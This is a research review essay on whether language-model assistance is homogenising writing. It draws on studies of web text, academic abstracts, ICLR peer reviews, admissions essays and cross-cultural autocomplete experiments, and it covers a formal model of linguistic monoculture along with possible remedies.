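Researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University tested whether the web had become less varied. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, they drew 33 monthly samples of English-language websites, from August 2022 to May 2025, and tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI. The data supported only two of them, that meaning was becoming less varied and sentiment more positive.

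A study whose abstract is quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) found no statistically significant evidence that AI text reduced stylistic diversity. This is the closest thing to a test of style across the whole web, and it doesn't support the popular view that everything online now sounds the same. But the test could have missed a small fall in diversity. The samples also start only about four months before ChatGPT's release, which is too short a period to show earlier trends.

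This result can be reconciled with the falling variance on Reddit. Writers on one forum already share a genre and an audience, so using the same tool could make their writing more alike fairly quickly. The web contains every genre, and AI-written pages could all resemble one another while still adding a new style to it. The two studies also measured style differently, and Sourati and colleagues mostly measured vocabulary.

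Visokay and colleagues compared six groups of websites and found that the two least-connected groups, which contain 71% of all pages, accounted for 79% of the growth in AI-generated or AI-edited pages between December 2021 and August 2026. A study of a well-known forum, a news site or an academic conference could therefore miss much of the change in public writing.

The rise in positive sentiment is a change in the average, so the web could still contain as many angry and miserable pages as before. None of the studies of public writing covered here, including those of research papers and peer reviews discussed below, measured whether the spread of sentiment had changed, so they give no direct evidence of whether public writing has lost emotional range since 2022.

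### Convergence that began before ChatGPT

There is good evidence that research writing was converging before language models became popular. Sourati and colleagues found that abstracts in computational linguistics and computer vision were losing variety from 2018. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) used a different method, testing how well a program could identify an author's native language (L1) from an English abstract. They found signs of an even earlier convergence in computational linguistics.

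Researchers who publish in English rarely make glaring errors, but their native languages still leave traces in their prose. Japanese, Chinese and Korean have no articles, for example, and their native speakers tend to use "the" and "a" less often. French, German and Italian authors tend to use more subordinate clauses. If these traces fade, programs will be less accurate at identifying where an author comes from.

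Utami and Sasano trained two language models on 1,600 abstracts from 1999–2021 to recognise eight groups of authors: American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They then tested the models on 1,200 abstracts of computational linguistics papers, 50 per group in each of three periods. They split the periods at 2016, when Google released its neural machine translation system, and at 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Neural machine translation gave researchers much more fluent translations than earlier systems had.

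| Year of publication | Correct with Qwen3-14B | Correct with Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With both models, accuracy fell most between the first two periods, and this fall was statistically significant. The later fall, after language models became widely available, was smaller and not significant.

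This is the strongest evidence that the convergence had an earlier cause. Machine translation is a plausible one, but the study can't show that the change began in 2016, because its first period covers everything up to 2015 and the traces could have been fading gradually for years. Utami and Sasano mention other possible causes, such as wider exposure to media in several languages, changes in research topics and the rapid growth in the number of papers.

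The study is much weaker evidence that language models had little effect. With only 400 abstracts per period, the margin of error for the change after 2022 is about plus or minus 7 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B, the true fall could have been as large as 8 points, about the same as the fall between the first two periods. Some papers published in 2023 must also have been written before GPT-4 came out, which would dilute any effect. But the models were trained on abstracts from 2021 or earlier, so new topics and fashions could have made the latest abstracts harder to classify even if authors still differed as much.

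The traces faded more for some groups than for others. Utami and Sasano scored each group using F1, which combines the share of the group's abstracts that a model identified with how often the model was right when it named that group. With Qwen3-14B, the score for Japanese authors fell from 0.76 to 0.55 and then to 0.46. The score for Chinese authors fell from 0.88 to 0.82 and then rose to 0.87. The researchers suggest that Chinese authors may use Chinese language models, which could affect their English differently, but they have no data on which tools the authors used.

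They also measured nine features of the abstracts directly. On three of these (the use of articles, the use of subordinate clauses and the share of words that carry content), the averages for the eight groups moved closer together in 2023–2025, after language models became widespread. But the researchers highlighted these three features because they had changed the most, so these results may exaggerate the overall convergence.

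To test how language models could affect these traces, Utami and Sasano had three models rewrite the abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to improving the fluency of the whole text. They always used different models to rewrite an abstract and to identify its author's native language. Rewriting lowered the average F1 score for abstracts from before 2016 from about 0.72 to between 0.37 and 0.57. Abstracts from 2023–2025 scored higher without this rewriting, at 0.60 to 0.62.

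Rewriting also lowered the scores of the 2023–2025 abstracts, by 0.20 to 0.26. If most of their authors had already used a model to rewrite the whole abstract, a second rewrite might be expected to lower the scores less, so it seems more likely that many used no model or used one for only a few sentences. As with van Nuenen's test of matching stories to their originals, part of the drop could come from a mean shift that disrupted the classifier. The experiment still shows that models can hide far more of an author's linguistic background than they seem to have hidden in practice by 2025.

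Papers at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction also started to change before ChatGPT. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* tested convergence directly in only one way, by measuring the share of distinct four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. This share averaged 0.39% between 2009 and 2020, was between 0.41% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026.

The rise began with papers submitted in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. It remained when the researchers removed phrases containing AI vocabulary, so it wasn't just the result of more people writing about AI. The return to the old level in 2026 also counts against language models as the cause, since more authors were presumably using them by then than ever. The measure is fairly crude, though, because it counts a phrase that appears in two papers the same as one that appears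 in all 25 papers drawn from a year. It could therefore miss a few stock phrases spreading to nearly everyone.

Average style changed faster once language models were available. The typical paper's Flesch reading ease, which is lower for harder texts, fell by 2.9 points between 1982 and 2020. It then dropped from 32.3 to 18.6 by 2026, with the largest fall in the final year. The researchers conclude that language models sped up a long drift toward denser prose but didn't start it. That reading of the averages seems reasonable, though they treat the 2026 figures as provisional because some of the sharpest changes occurred in that year alone.

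"Delve" became more common even in papers that didn't mention language models. In 2024, it appeared 0.59 times per 10,000 words in those papers and 0.76 times in papers that did mention them, compared with 0.07 across all papers in 2022. The increase therefore didn't come only from researchers studying chatbots or quoting their output. Of 17 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 11 had more than doubled in frequency at the conference by 2024, but only six were still at that level in 2026.

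These findings make it hard to estimate how much of the recent convergence is due to language models. If abstracts had kept converging at their pre-2022 rate, they would have been more alike by 2024 even without ChatGPT. Sourati and colleagues' equation accounts for this earlier trend, so the steepening of the decline after ChatGPT's release is better evidence of the models' influence than the decline itself. But the equation assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line, and better machine translation or a surge of new authors could have made it steeper anyway.

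### AI-written peer reviews

Peer review is useful for studying the effects of AI because several people write about the same paper. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. An earlier analysis of the conference's 75,000 reviews had flagged 21% as AI-generated, although reviewers were prohibited from using AI to write them.

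The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that, according to the detector, had one review written entirely by a person and another written entirely by a model. They then had GPT-4o identify the strengths and weaknesses that each review discussed. Because both kinds of review covered the same papers, differences in the papers' quality can't explain the results.

The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, which doesn't match these averages. Human reviewers were 58% more likely than AI reviewers to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to discuss reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to discuss whether a method would work at larger scale.

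This is good evidence that AI-written reviews differ from human ones on average. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the models, because reviewers who break the rules to save time may also be more lenient or know less about the topic. The detector may also have misclassified some reviews.

The study's main text doesn't measure whether the AI-written reviews were more like one another than the human reviews were. A paper with one human review and one AI-written review might receive more varied comments than a paper with two human reviews, if one discusses clarity and the other reproducibility. Homogenisation would be a greater concern for papers whose reviews all came from models. Researchers could test for it by checking whether two AI-written reviews of the same paper are more alike than two human reviews of it.

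### From writing into speech

Chatbot vocabulary also seems to have entered speech. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites a study by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of AI writing had become more common in spontaneous academic speech on podcasts. To estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release, they compared the use of these words with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison data chosen to follow the same path before the release. Any gap that opens between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

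Juzek also cites research that found a shift toward AI-preferred words in unscripted spoken English, and suggests that repeated exposure may be the reason. As people keep seeing a word in chatbot answers and AI-assisted articles, it starts to seem more natural to use. Speech is a better test of this idea than writing because people speaking spontaneously can't paste in a chatbot's sentences, though some may repeat wording from notes that a model helped them prepare.

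If people pick up words this way, some of the chatbot vocabulary in recent articles and papers may come from writers who didn't use a model for that text. A detector or a word list can't reliably separate these writers from people who pasted the words in. But the evidence from speech is about how often people use particular words, and two speakers who have both started saying "delve" may otherwise talk as differently as before.

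## Whose style do writers converge on, and who gains or loses?

Writers who use language models seem to converge on the style of educated, fairly well-off English speakers. The evidence is stronger for class and culture than for gender or politics. This convergence can help people who write in a second language, but readers who suspect them of using AI may rate their work lower.

### Which applicants do models write like?

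*Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with college admissions essays written before ChatGPT. The human essays came from 35,789 Latino applicants to the University of California and 10,619 applicants to an engineering school at a selective private university. The models answered the same questions, and the researchers used LIWC to count 76 features of style, such as long words, verbs and articles.

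For each feature that differed between two groups of applicants, they checked which group was closer to the models.

| Groups compared | Features that differed | Features on which the models were closer to the more advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 29 | 66–79% (men) |
| Parents without and with a degree | 37 | 76–81% (with a degree) |
| Neighbourhoods with few and many friendships across social classes | 25 | 80–92% (many) |

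On many features, the models' essays were further from both groups' essays than the two groups' essays were from each other, so these results don't mean that the models' essays could pass for those of privileged students. Suppose applicants whose parents have no degree use 15 long words per 100, other applicants use 16, and a model uses 25. The model is closer to the second group but far from both.

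Alvero and colleagues also matched each model essay with the most similar human essay across all the features. At the private university, 96% of GPT-3.5's matches were by applicants with a graduate parent, compared with 80% of all applicants. At the University of California, the figures were 46% and 44%, so parents' education made little difference there. The results for gender depended on the model. At the University of California, where 62% of applicants were women, women wrote 72% of GPT-3.5's matches but only 45% of GPT-4's. The claim that models write like men is therefore much weaker than the claim that they write like people from advantaged backgrounds.

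The experiment used full drafts from two models that are now old. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), analysed 81,663 applications submitted to a selective US university between 2020 and 2024. In 2020, applicants who were too poor to pay the application fee used shorter words and simpler prose, on average, than other applicants. By 2024, the two groups' averages were close, mostly because the poorer applicants' writing had changed more.

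One would expect this if models move people toward the style of better-off students. But the gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT, and the data include only one full admissions cycle after its release. Lee and colleagues also compared group averages, which can converge even if the writing of individuals within each group varies as much as before.

### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on convergence between cultures. The participants were 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had lived there all their lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half (36 Indians and 29 Americans) saw suggestions of up to ten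 words from GPT-4o as they typed.

The average cosine similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 when neither writer had AI suggestions and 0.54 when both did. The table shows how much the suggestions increased similarity, in standard deviations.

| Texts compared | Who had suggestions | Increase in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Indians with other Indians | Everyone | 0.26 |
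| Americans with other Americans | Everyone | 0.33 |
| Indians with Americans | Everyone | 0.44 |
| Indians with Americans | Only the Indians | 0.22 |
| Indians with Americans | Only the Americans | 0.12 |

The last two rows are the main evidence that Indians moved toward American writing more than Americans moved toward Indian writing. All the effects are small by the usual convention, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether 0.22 was significantly larger than 0.12. They also treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them. The Indian participants took more of their text from the model (53%, compared with 42% for the Americans), which could explain part of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier use is part of how the technology affects different cultures. That is reasonable, but some of the extra convergence would then come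 from how much Indians used the suggestions rather than from how Western the suggestions were.

A change in vocabulary gives some further evidence that the Indian texts moved toward the American ones. Without suggestions, the Indian texts had a lower type-token ratio than the American texts. With suggestions, the Indian ratio rose to the American level, while the American ratio stayed about the same.

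The emails provide the best evidence that style changed as well as content, because a request for leave contains few references to food or festivals. A program could tell whether an Indian or an American had written an email 83% of the time when the writer had no suggestions, but only 60% of the time when the writer had them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the drop, since errors fell by similar amounts in both countries' texts. GPT-4o often suggested phrases such as "finds you well", and both groups may have converged on its standard email, so the test doesn't show that the Indian emails became American.

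Agarwal and colleagues also checked the texts for lost cultural detail. One Indian participant, who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but not the goddess, and called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth". A model's suggestions might lead writers to leave out this kind of detail, but different people wrote the two texts, and the second writer might not have mentioned Laxmi anyway.

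### Guessing who wrote a text

If polishing removes the habits that distinguish groups of people, it should also make a writer's characteristics harder to guess. Sourati and colleagues tested this by having models polish texts by people whose characteristics they knew. The texts were speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, essays by 2,348 psychology students, Facebook posts by 2,691 people and 57 people's reactions to news stories. Everyone except the members of Congress had also filled in questionnaires about their personality, moral values or empathy.

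The researchers trained programs to guess these characteristics from original texts, then tested them on other originals and on polished versions. The table gives F1 scores, the accuracy measure Utami and Sasano used for authors' native languages. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Characteristic | Original | Polished | Random guessing | Advantage over guessing that survived |
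|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 64% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 61% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 58% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 53% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 48% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 15% |

Sourati and colleagues report that the programs' scores fell by an average of about 6 percentage points after polishing. The programs were never much better than guessing, so the drop amounted to between a third and a half of their advantage for most characteristics and nearly all of it for age. Part of the drop may come from the study's design, because the researchers kept only programs that had beaten random guessing on the original texts. Some of those had probably been lucky, and their scores would tend to fall on any new version of the texts.

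The programs also never trained on polished texts, so retraining might recover some of the lost accuracy, as it did for toxicity and politeness in Chen and Chen's experiment. Sourati and colleagues' results therefore show that existing tools become less accurate on them, but not how much information about the writer is permanently lost.

The errors were mostly systematic. After a text was polished, the programs more often classified its writer as older, male, a Democrat, less empathetic and more concerned with morality. The shifts toward "Democrat" and "older" were large, while those toward "male" and "less empathetic" were small.

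The programs learned to infer age, gender and party from speeches given in Congress between 1873 and 2017. Women didn't enter Congress until 1917 and remained rare for decades, so a program could have learned to treat old-fashioned formal speech as male. Polishing might then make any text seem more "male" just by making it more formal. The results therefore don't establish that models write like elderly male Democrats. The empathy result comes from only 57 people and concerns their general disposition. Chen and Chen measured the empathy expressed in messages and found that polishing raised it slightly on average.

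### Known links between words and traits

Psychologists have long used word counts to study personality. Sourati and colleagues tested whether some established links between word use and personality remain after a language model polishes the text. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect link.

| Trait and type of word | Original | Polished | Sourati and colleagues' verdict |
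|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for purity, religious words | 0.206 | 0.211 | Survived |
| Neuroticism, negative emotion words | 0.190 | 0.199 | Survived |
| Loyalty, words about friends | 0.075 | 0.060 | Lost |
| Extraversion, pronouns | 0.064 | 0.055 | Lost |
| Age, words about the future | −0.090 | −0.037 | Lost |

The verdicts exaggerate the losses because they depend on whether each correlation was statistically significant. The link between extraversion and pronouns hardly changed, but it fell just below the threshold for significance. The verdict on loyalty is odder, because a correlation of 0.060 across more than 3,600 texts would normally be significant. It would be better to test whether each correlation changed by more than chance would explain.

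Some links weakened considerably. Women used more negative emotion words than men by a quarter of a standard deviation in the original speeches, but by less than a tenth after a model polished them. So researchers who study gender or age through word counts have good reason to check whether a model edited their recent texts, though those who study neuroticism may have less need to.

Sourati and colleagues go further and warn that polishing could make it harder to detect depression or suicidal thoughts. They didn't test this, and none of their datasets included clinical diagnoses. Their closest evidence is the link between negative emotion words and neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and low mood, which survived polishing. Chen and Chen also found that most of the distress in short messages remained after polishing. These results are somewhat reassuring, but reactions to news stories and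 student essays are a poor guide to how someone writes in a crisis. A correlation of 0.19 would be far too weak to screen individuals even without polishing.

The claim about hiring is untested too. Sourati and colleagues argue that employers may favour polished applications that fit their expectations over more distinctive, less conventionally polished ones, but they studied no employers or job applications. The closest evidence from real decisions comes from university admissions, where readers seem to penalise AI-written prose when they notice it.

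### Do second-language writers benefit?

The strongest argument for convergence is that it spares people from being judged on their English. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) provide some of the best evidence on this in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, which covers 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays, and the programme banned AI use.

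In 2025, a detector flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. It flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often, which has been a problem with some other detectors.

Essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, most of all among international applicants. To measure quality, Isley and colleagues had a language model score seven aspects of each essay, then weighted the scores to match admissions officers' ratings as closely as possible. Grammar, style and clarity improved a lot, while substance (such as evidence of leadership) improved less. The gains remained when the researchers accounted for changes in who applied. This is good evidence that readers received clearer essays and that weak English held applicants back less.

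Suggestions also saved time in the experiment with Indian and American writers. Indians finished each text 35% faster and Americans 30% faster, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that Americans gained more. That is true only of the gain per accepted suggestion, and Indians accepted more suggestions. The participants were fluent enough to work on an English-language platform, so the benefit could be larger for people who struggle with English.

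Better essays didn't give AI users an advantage in admissions. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 other facts about the applicants. AI users submitted an average of 2.3 such essays, so their chance of admission was about 3.5 points lower in total. Among applicants whose essays were equally good, it was about 6 points lower.

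These figures compare users with similar non-users, so they don't show what would have happened to the same people without AI. Applicants who find writing difficult may be more likely to use a chatbot, and their unaided essays might have hurt their chances even more. The files contain test scores and grades but no sample of unaided writing, so this remains possible.

To test whether readers could recognise AI writing, the researchers gave five admissions officers a set of essays, about half of them AI-written. The officers did better than chance but made many mistakes. Of the essays they thought were more likely AI than human, the detector classified 32% as human. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. After adjusting for both suspicion and quality, the researchers detected no difference in ratings between AI-written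 and human-written essays. An applicant who writes smooth, formal English without help could therefore receive a lower rating because other people use AI.

This penalty might not apply elsewhere. Officers who knew that the programme banned AI had a reason to mark down suspected essays, but a complaints department has no such rule. Shin and colleagues estimate that using a model raised consumers' chances of getting relief from financial firms, which suggests that polished English can help where readers care mainly about the facts.

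### Privacy and fairness

Hiding a writer's background can also be an advantage. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that weaker personal cues could reduce surveillance and discrimination, because companies can't profile people by their prose if everyone writes alike. Alvero and colleagues used only word counts and punctuation in admissions essays to explain 57% of the variation in how socially connected University of California applicants' neighbourhoods were, but only 15% for applicants to the private university. *AI and Holistic Review* (2019) describes income as a known source of bias in college admissions, so removing its traces from essays could in principle make decisions fairer.

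The evidence suggests that polishing text with a language model only partly protects writers from profiling. Programs could still guess writers' gender, party and personality from polished texts better than chance, and a profiler could train new programs on such texts. Writers who use an online chatbot also reveal their style to the company that runs it, because they have to send the chatbot their original draft.

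There is even less evidence that similar prose leads to fairer treatment. In Lee and colleagues' data, the essays of poorer and richer applicants became more alike on average, but the gap between the groups' chances of being admitted or waitlisted grew from 10.7 to 14.0 percentage points. Language models may not have widened the gap, because it had started to change in 2022, probably when the university altered its rules on test scores during the pandemic.

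Lee and colleagues also scored each 2024 essay from 0 to 1 for how much of it resembled text by GPT-4o. Compared with similar applicants who scored 0, those who scored 0.13 had 11% lower odds of success if they were richer and 22% lower odds if they were poorer. The association was about twice as strong for poorer applicants, whom models might have been expected to help most.

It isn't clear why. Lee and colleagues suggest that readers may be more suspicious of polished prose from poorer applicants, but they didn't interview or test any readers. Among applicants with some model-like text, the poorer ones also wrote shorter essays with less varied vocabulary, so they may have used the tools less effectively. Part of each score must also reflect ordinary human phrasing, because scores already averaged 0.03 to 0.05 before ChatGPT, compared with 0.10 for poorer applicants and 0.08 for richer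 ones in 2024. Applicants who rely on stock phrases might write weaker essays and get higher scores even if they never used a model.

Admissions officers also see an applicant's school, grades and references, so a polished essay does little to hide a disadvantaged background. It may even hide that the applicant writes well despite having little help, which an officer might have given credit for. Polishing seems more likely to make decisions fairer when the reader sees only the text, but none of these studies tested that.

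### Are writers choosing this freely?

One reply to these worries is that nobody has to accept a model's wording, and Agarwal and colleagues' data partly support it. Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first as a favourite festival, but 14% of Indians with suggestions wrote about Christmas, hardly more than the 13% of those without them. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity it suggested. People seem able to reject a suggestion when it doesn't match their tastes.

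Writers may have less control over changes they don't notice. Someone who means to write about Diwali will see at once that "Christmas" is wrong, but is unlikely to notice that an email's vocabulary has moved toward an American average. A writer can ask a chatbot to keep a regional expression, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that autocomplete usually takes no such instructions, and that some web browsers switch it on by default.

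Satisfaction is also an imperfect guide to whether people are getting what they want. The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial reported a loss of voice but were still satisfied, perhaps because they judged that a quick, competent essay was worth that loss. That would be a sensible choice for a paid task on whether money leads to happiness, but the same people might decide differently about a letter to a friend.

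Even a fully informed choice can affect other people. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, each writer had a good reason to accept the model's ideas, but readers who wanted many different stories were left with less variety. In admissions, some of the harm falls on applicants who write without a model, who now compete with better-polished essays. If their own prose sounds like a chatbot's, they also can't easily prove they wrote it.

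## Will the convergence continue, and can it be limited?

People's writing will probably keep converging as more of them use the same few models, but they needn't all end up writing alike. In the most detailed theory, convergence levels off as long as writers keep some attachment to their own style. The simplest remedy with good evidence is to ask the model for narrow edits. Tests of more elaborate remedies have mostly measured how good each text was, or how varied one model's answers were, rather than whether different people's writing stayed different.

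### A theory of where convergence stops

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) describes each writer's style as a set of probabilities over features, such as particular words or sentence patterns. For example, when choosing between "do not" and "don't", one writer might use "do not" 90% of the time and another 10%, while the language model they share uses it 80% of the time.

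Each time people write with the model, their style moves part of the way toward a target:

target = (1 − λ) × r_i + λ × q

Here r_i is the style that writer i prefers, q is the model's style, and λ is the pressure to conform, which might come from employers or reviewers who reward polished prose. The target is the writer's own style when λ is 0 and the model's when λ is 1.

With λ at 0.5, the first writer settles at 85%, halfway between 90% and 80%. The second settles at 45%, halfway between 10% and 80%. The gap between them falls from 80 percentage points to 40 and then stays there, because their own preferences continue to offset the model's influence. The adaptation rate controls how quickly this happens. If each round of writing closes a tenth of the remaining distance, the writers are about halfway to their targets after seven rounds. But nobody knows how long a round lasts in practice,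 so the theory can't predict when convergence will level off.

Text that people write with a model can also end up in its later training data. If the developer keeps retraining the model on these two writers' text, the model moves toward their average while they move toward the model. The model ends up at 50%, and the writers at 70% and 30%. That 40-point gap is the same as with the fixed model, so retraining has moved the shared norm without bringing the writers any closer together than before.

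That result depends on both writers feeling the same pressure to conform. If only the first conforms, the gap is smaller with the retrained model (53 points) than with the fixed one (75 points). If only the second conforms, the gap is larger with the retrained model (53 points) than with the fixed one (45 points). In both cases, the retrained model is closer to the writer who does not conform, whose text adds more personal style to the training data.

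To measure diversity across a whole group, Thejaswi and colleagues take the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between every pair of writers. For two styles p and s, with x as the midpoint between them, it is

JS(p, s) = ½ KL(p ‖ x) + ½ KL(s ‖ x)

where KL(p ‖ x) is the sum of p_k × log(p_k / x_k) over all the features k. Before the two writers use a model, their midpoint is 50%, so each KL term is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5), or 0.368. Identical styles score 0, and styles with nothing in common score 0.693.

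| | First writer | Second writer | Gap (points) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using a model | 90% | 10% | 80 | 0.368 |
| Shared model, fixed | 85% | 45% | 40 | 0.092 |
| Shared model, retrained on their text | 70% | 30% | 40 | 0.082 |
| Personalised models | 80% | 20% | 60 | 0.193 |

The divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so halving the gap between writers cuts it by about three-quarters. The percentage fall in divergence therefore looks larger than the change in the gap itself. The divergence also differs slightly between the fixed and retrained models, even though the gap is the same, because a gap of a given size adds more to the divergence near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Thejaswi and colleagues therefore check their results with a plain squared distance.

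In the last row of the table, each writer has their own copy of the model. Each copy learns partly from its owner's text and partly from everyone's, and ρ is the owner's share. When ρ is two-thirds, the copies settle at 70% and 30%, and the writers at 80% and 20%. When ρ is 1, each copy eventually learns its owner's style completely, and the writers return to 90% and 10%.

Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with ten features each over 200 rounds, giving the writers different levels of pressure to conform. Average divergence started at about 0.175 and ended at 0.057 with a shared retrained model, 0.095 with personalised models and ρ at two-thirds, and 0.171 with ρ at 1. Even with personalised models, diversity dropped below its final level before partly recovering, because every copy of the model started out the same. A new personal assistant might make its users sound more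 alike until it has learned enough about each of them.

All of this is theory. The simulated writers are random numbers, and nobody has estimated λ or ρ from real people's writing. The theory also leaves out everything else that shapes how people write, including colleagues, editors and books.

The most important assumption is that people's preferred styles never change. If the two writers instead came to prefer whatever style they had settled into, the gap with the fixed model would halve again from 40 points to 20, then to 10, and eventually disappear. The limited evidence on lasting habits is somewhat reassuring, since most of the similarity in Liu and colleagues' experiment vanished as soon as the students worked without ChatGPT. But those students had used ChatGPT on only five days, whereas many people have now used chatbots for years.

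### The price of monoculture

Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why people would conform in the first place. In their account, a writer gains b from sounding clear and standard, loses c from departing from their own style, and gains θ from being different from other writers. When one writer conforms, the others have less to contrast with, but the writer has no reason to take their loss into account. If everyone has the same b, c and θ, the conformity that people choose for themselves and the conformity that would be best for the group are

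λ chosen = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

λ best for the group = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

If the numerator of either formula is negative, the value is 0. The second formula has 2θ because a writer's distinctiveness is worth θ to that writer and another θ to everyone else combined.

Suppose b is 3 and both c and θ are 1. People choose a λ of two-thirds, although one-half would be best for the group, so the differences between writers shrink to a third of their original size instead of a half. The "price of monoculture" is the diversity at the group's best λ divided by the diversity at the λ people choose. Diversity is a squared distance, so the price is (1/2)² / (1/3)², or 2.25. If b is 2 instead, people choose a λ of one-half, but the group would be better off if nobody conformed, and the price rises to 4.

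If θ is 0, the two formulas agree and the price is 1, so conformity causes the group no loss. The price is probably close to 1 for refund requests and likely higher for college admissions essays. The theory includes only the writers' gains and losses, so if readers also value variety, the total loss from conformity would be larger.

The formulas assume, for convenience, that writers' differences from the model are unrelated to one another. Even a writer who refuses to conform then loses out when others do, because the theory measures distinctiveness by how far apart styles are, not by how rare they are. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that the loss can become a gain if two writers differ from the model in the same way. If both prefer short, blunt sentences and the one already closer to the model's style conforms further, the other becomes more distinctive. Nobody has measured b, c or θ,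 so the theory explains how free choices could produce too much conformity but can't show that they have.

### Personalised assistants

The email assistant PersonaMail adapts to its user by saving preferences rather than retraining the model. Before drafting, the user works through a panel of considerations, such as their relationship with the recipient and the risks of the message. The assistant divides the email into parts, such as the opening, the purpose and the justification, so the user can make one part warmer without changing the others. It saves approaches that worked and offers one-click fixes based on the user's earlier edits. In an early interview, one person complained of always having to replace "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting because no tool saved it.

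In *PersonaMail*, 16 participants rated their drafts 5.81 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.31 for drafts from standard chatbot interfaces, and reported 24.5% less mental effort. Working through the panel takes time, but when participants reused a saved approach, setup was 58.5% shorter and they finished those later emails 42% faster. These benefits are large, but the sample is small.

The results concern quality, effort and speed, so they don't show whether the participants' emails differed more from one another. Remembering a personal greeting should help keep people's emails distinct. But everyone works through the same list of considerations, which could lead them to the same strategy. Two people withdrawing from a conference might both acknowledge the inconvenience, give a brief reason and offer to help next year.

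Personalised suggestions can also match a writer's general manner without capturing anything individual. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), an assistant with a sample of the writer's prose matched its formality and rhythm, while one without a sample drifted into generic professional language. After seeing a personal statement for graduate school, the assistant suggested "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact". This suits a formal, ambitious statement, but it would suit thousands of other applicants equally well. The researchers also gave the assistant the persona of an encouraging coach, whose polished attitude varied little between writers and sometimes overpowered the writer's own voice.

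So neither study shows that personalisation restored variety across writers. A direct test would randomly assign people to personalised assistants or a shared one, then compare how much the texts differ within each group.

### Two assistants instead of one

The evidence is better for giving each writer two assistants with different roles. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* reports a trial in which people wrote one creative and one argumentative essay. Some worked alone, some had either ChatGPT or Claude as a general assistant, and others had both, each with its own role. For creative essays, one assistant commented on imagination and voice while the other dealt with structure and craft. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence.

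| | Average similarity of key points | Gain in quality over working alone (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 | 0.23 |

This trial compared writers with one another, which makes it more relevant than most tests of remedies. People with two assistants had ideas about as varied as those of people with none. But the difference between one assistant and two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), so the trial doesn't firmly establish that two are better. It also measured only ideas, so the essays' style could have converged in every group that had help.

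People with two assistants got specialised roles, two companies' models and a second source of feedback all at once, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference. The specialised roles may have mattered more than the choice of models, since the people with one assistant were split between ChatGPT and Claude and their ideas still became more alike.

However, the second assistant left more people feeling overwhelmed or confused, and one person found it distracting when suggestions from both assistants popped up beside the essay. Essay quality was slightly lower than with one assistant, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

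### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues developed verbalized sampling, a way of wording requests, to undo the narrowing they attribute to preference training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical response to a request for several answers with probabilities is a spread of answers similar to the spread the model learned before preference training. Asking only for answers with a probability below 10% increases the variety further.

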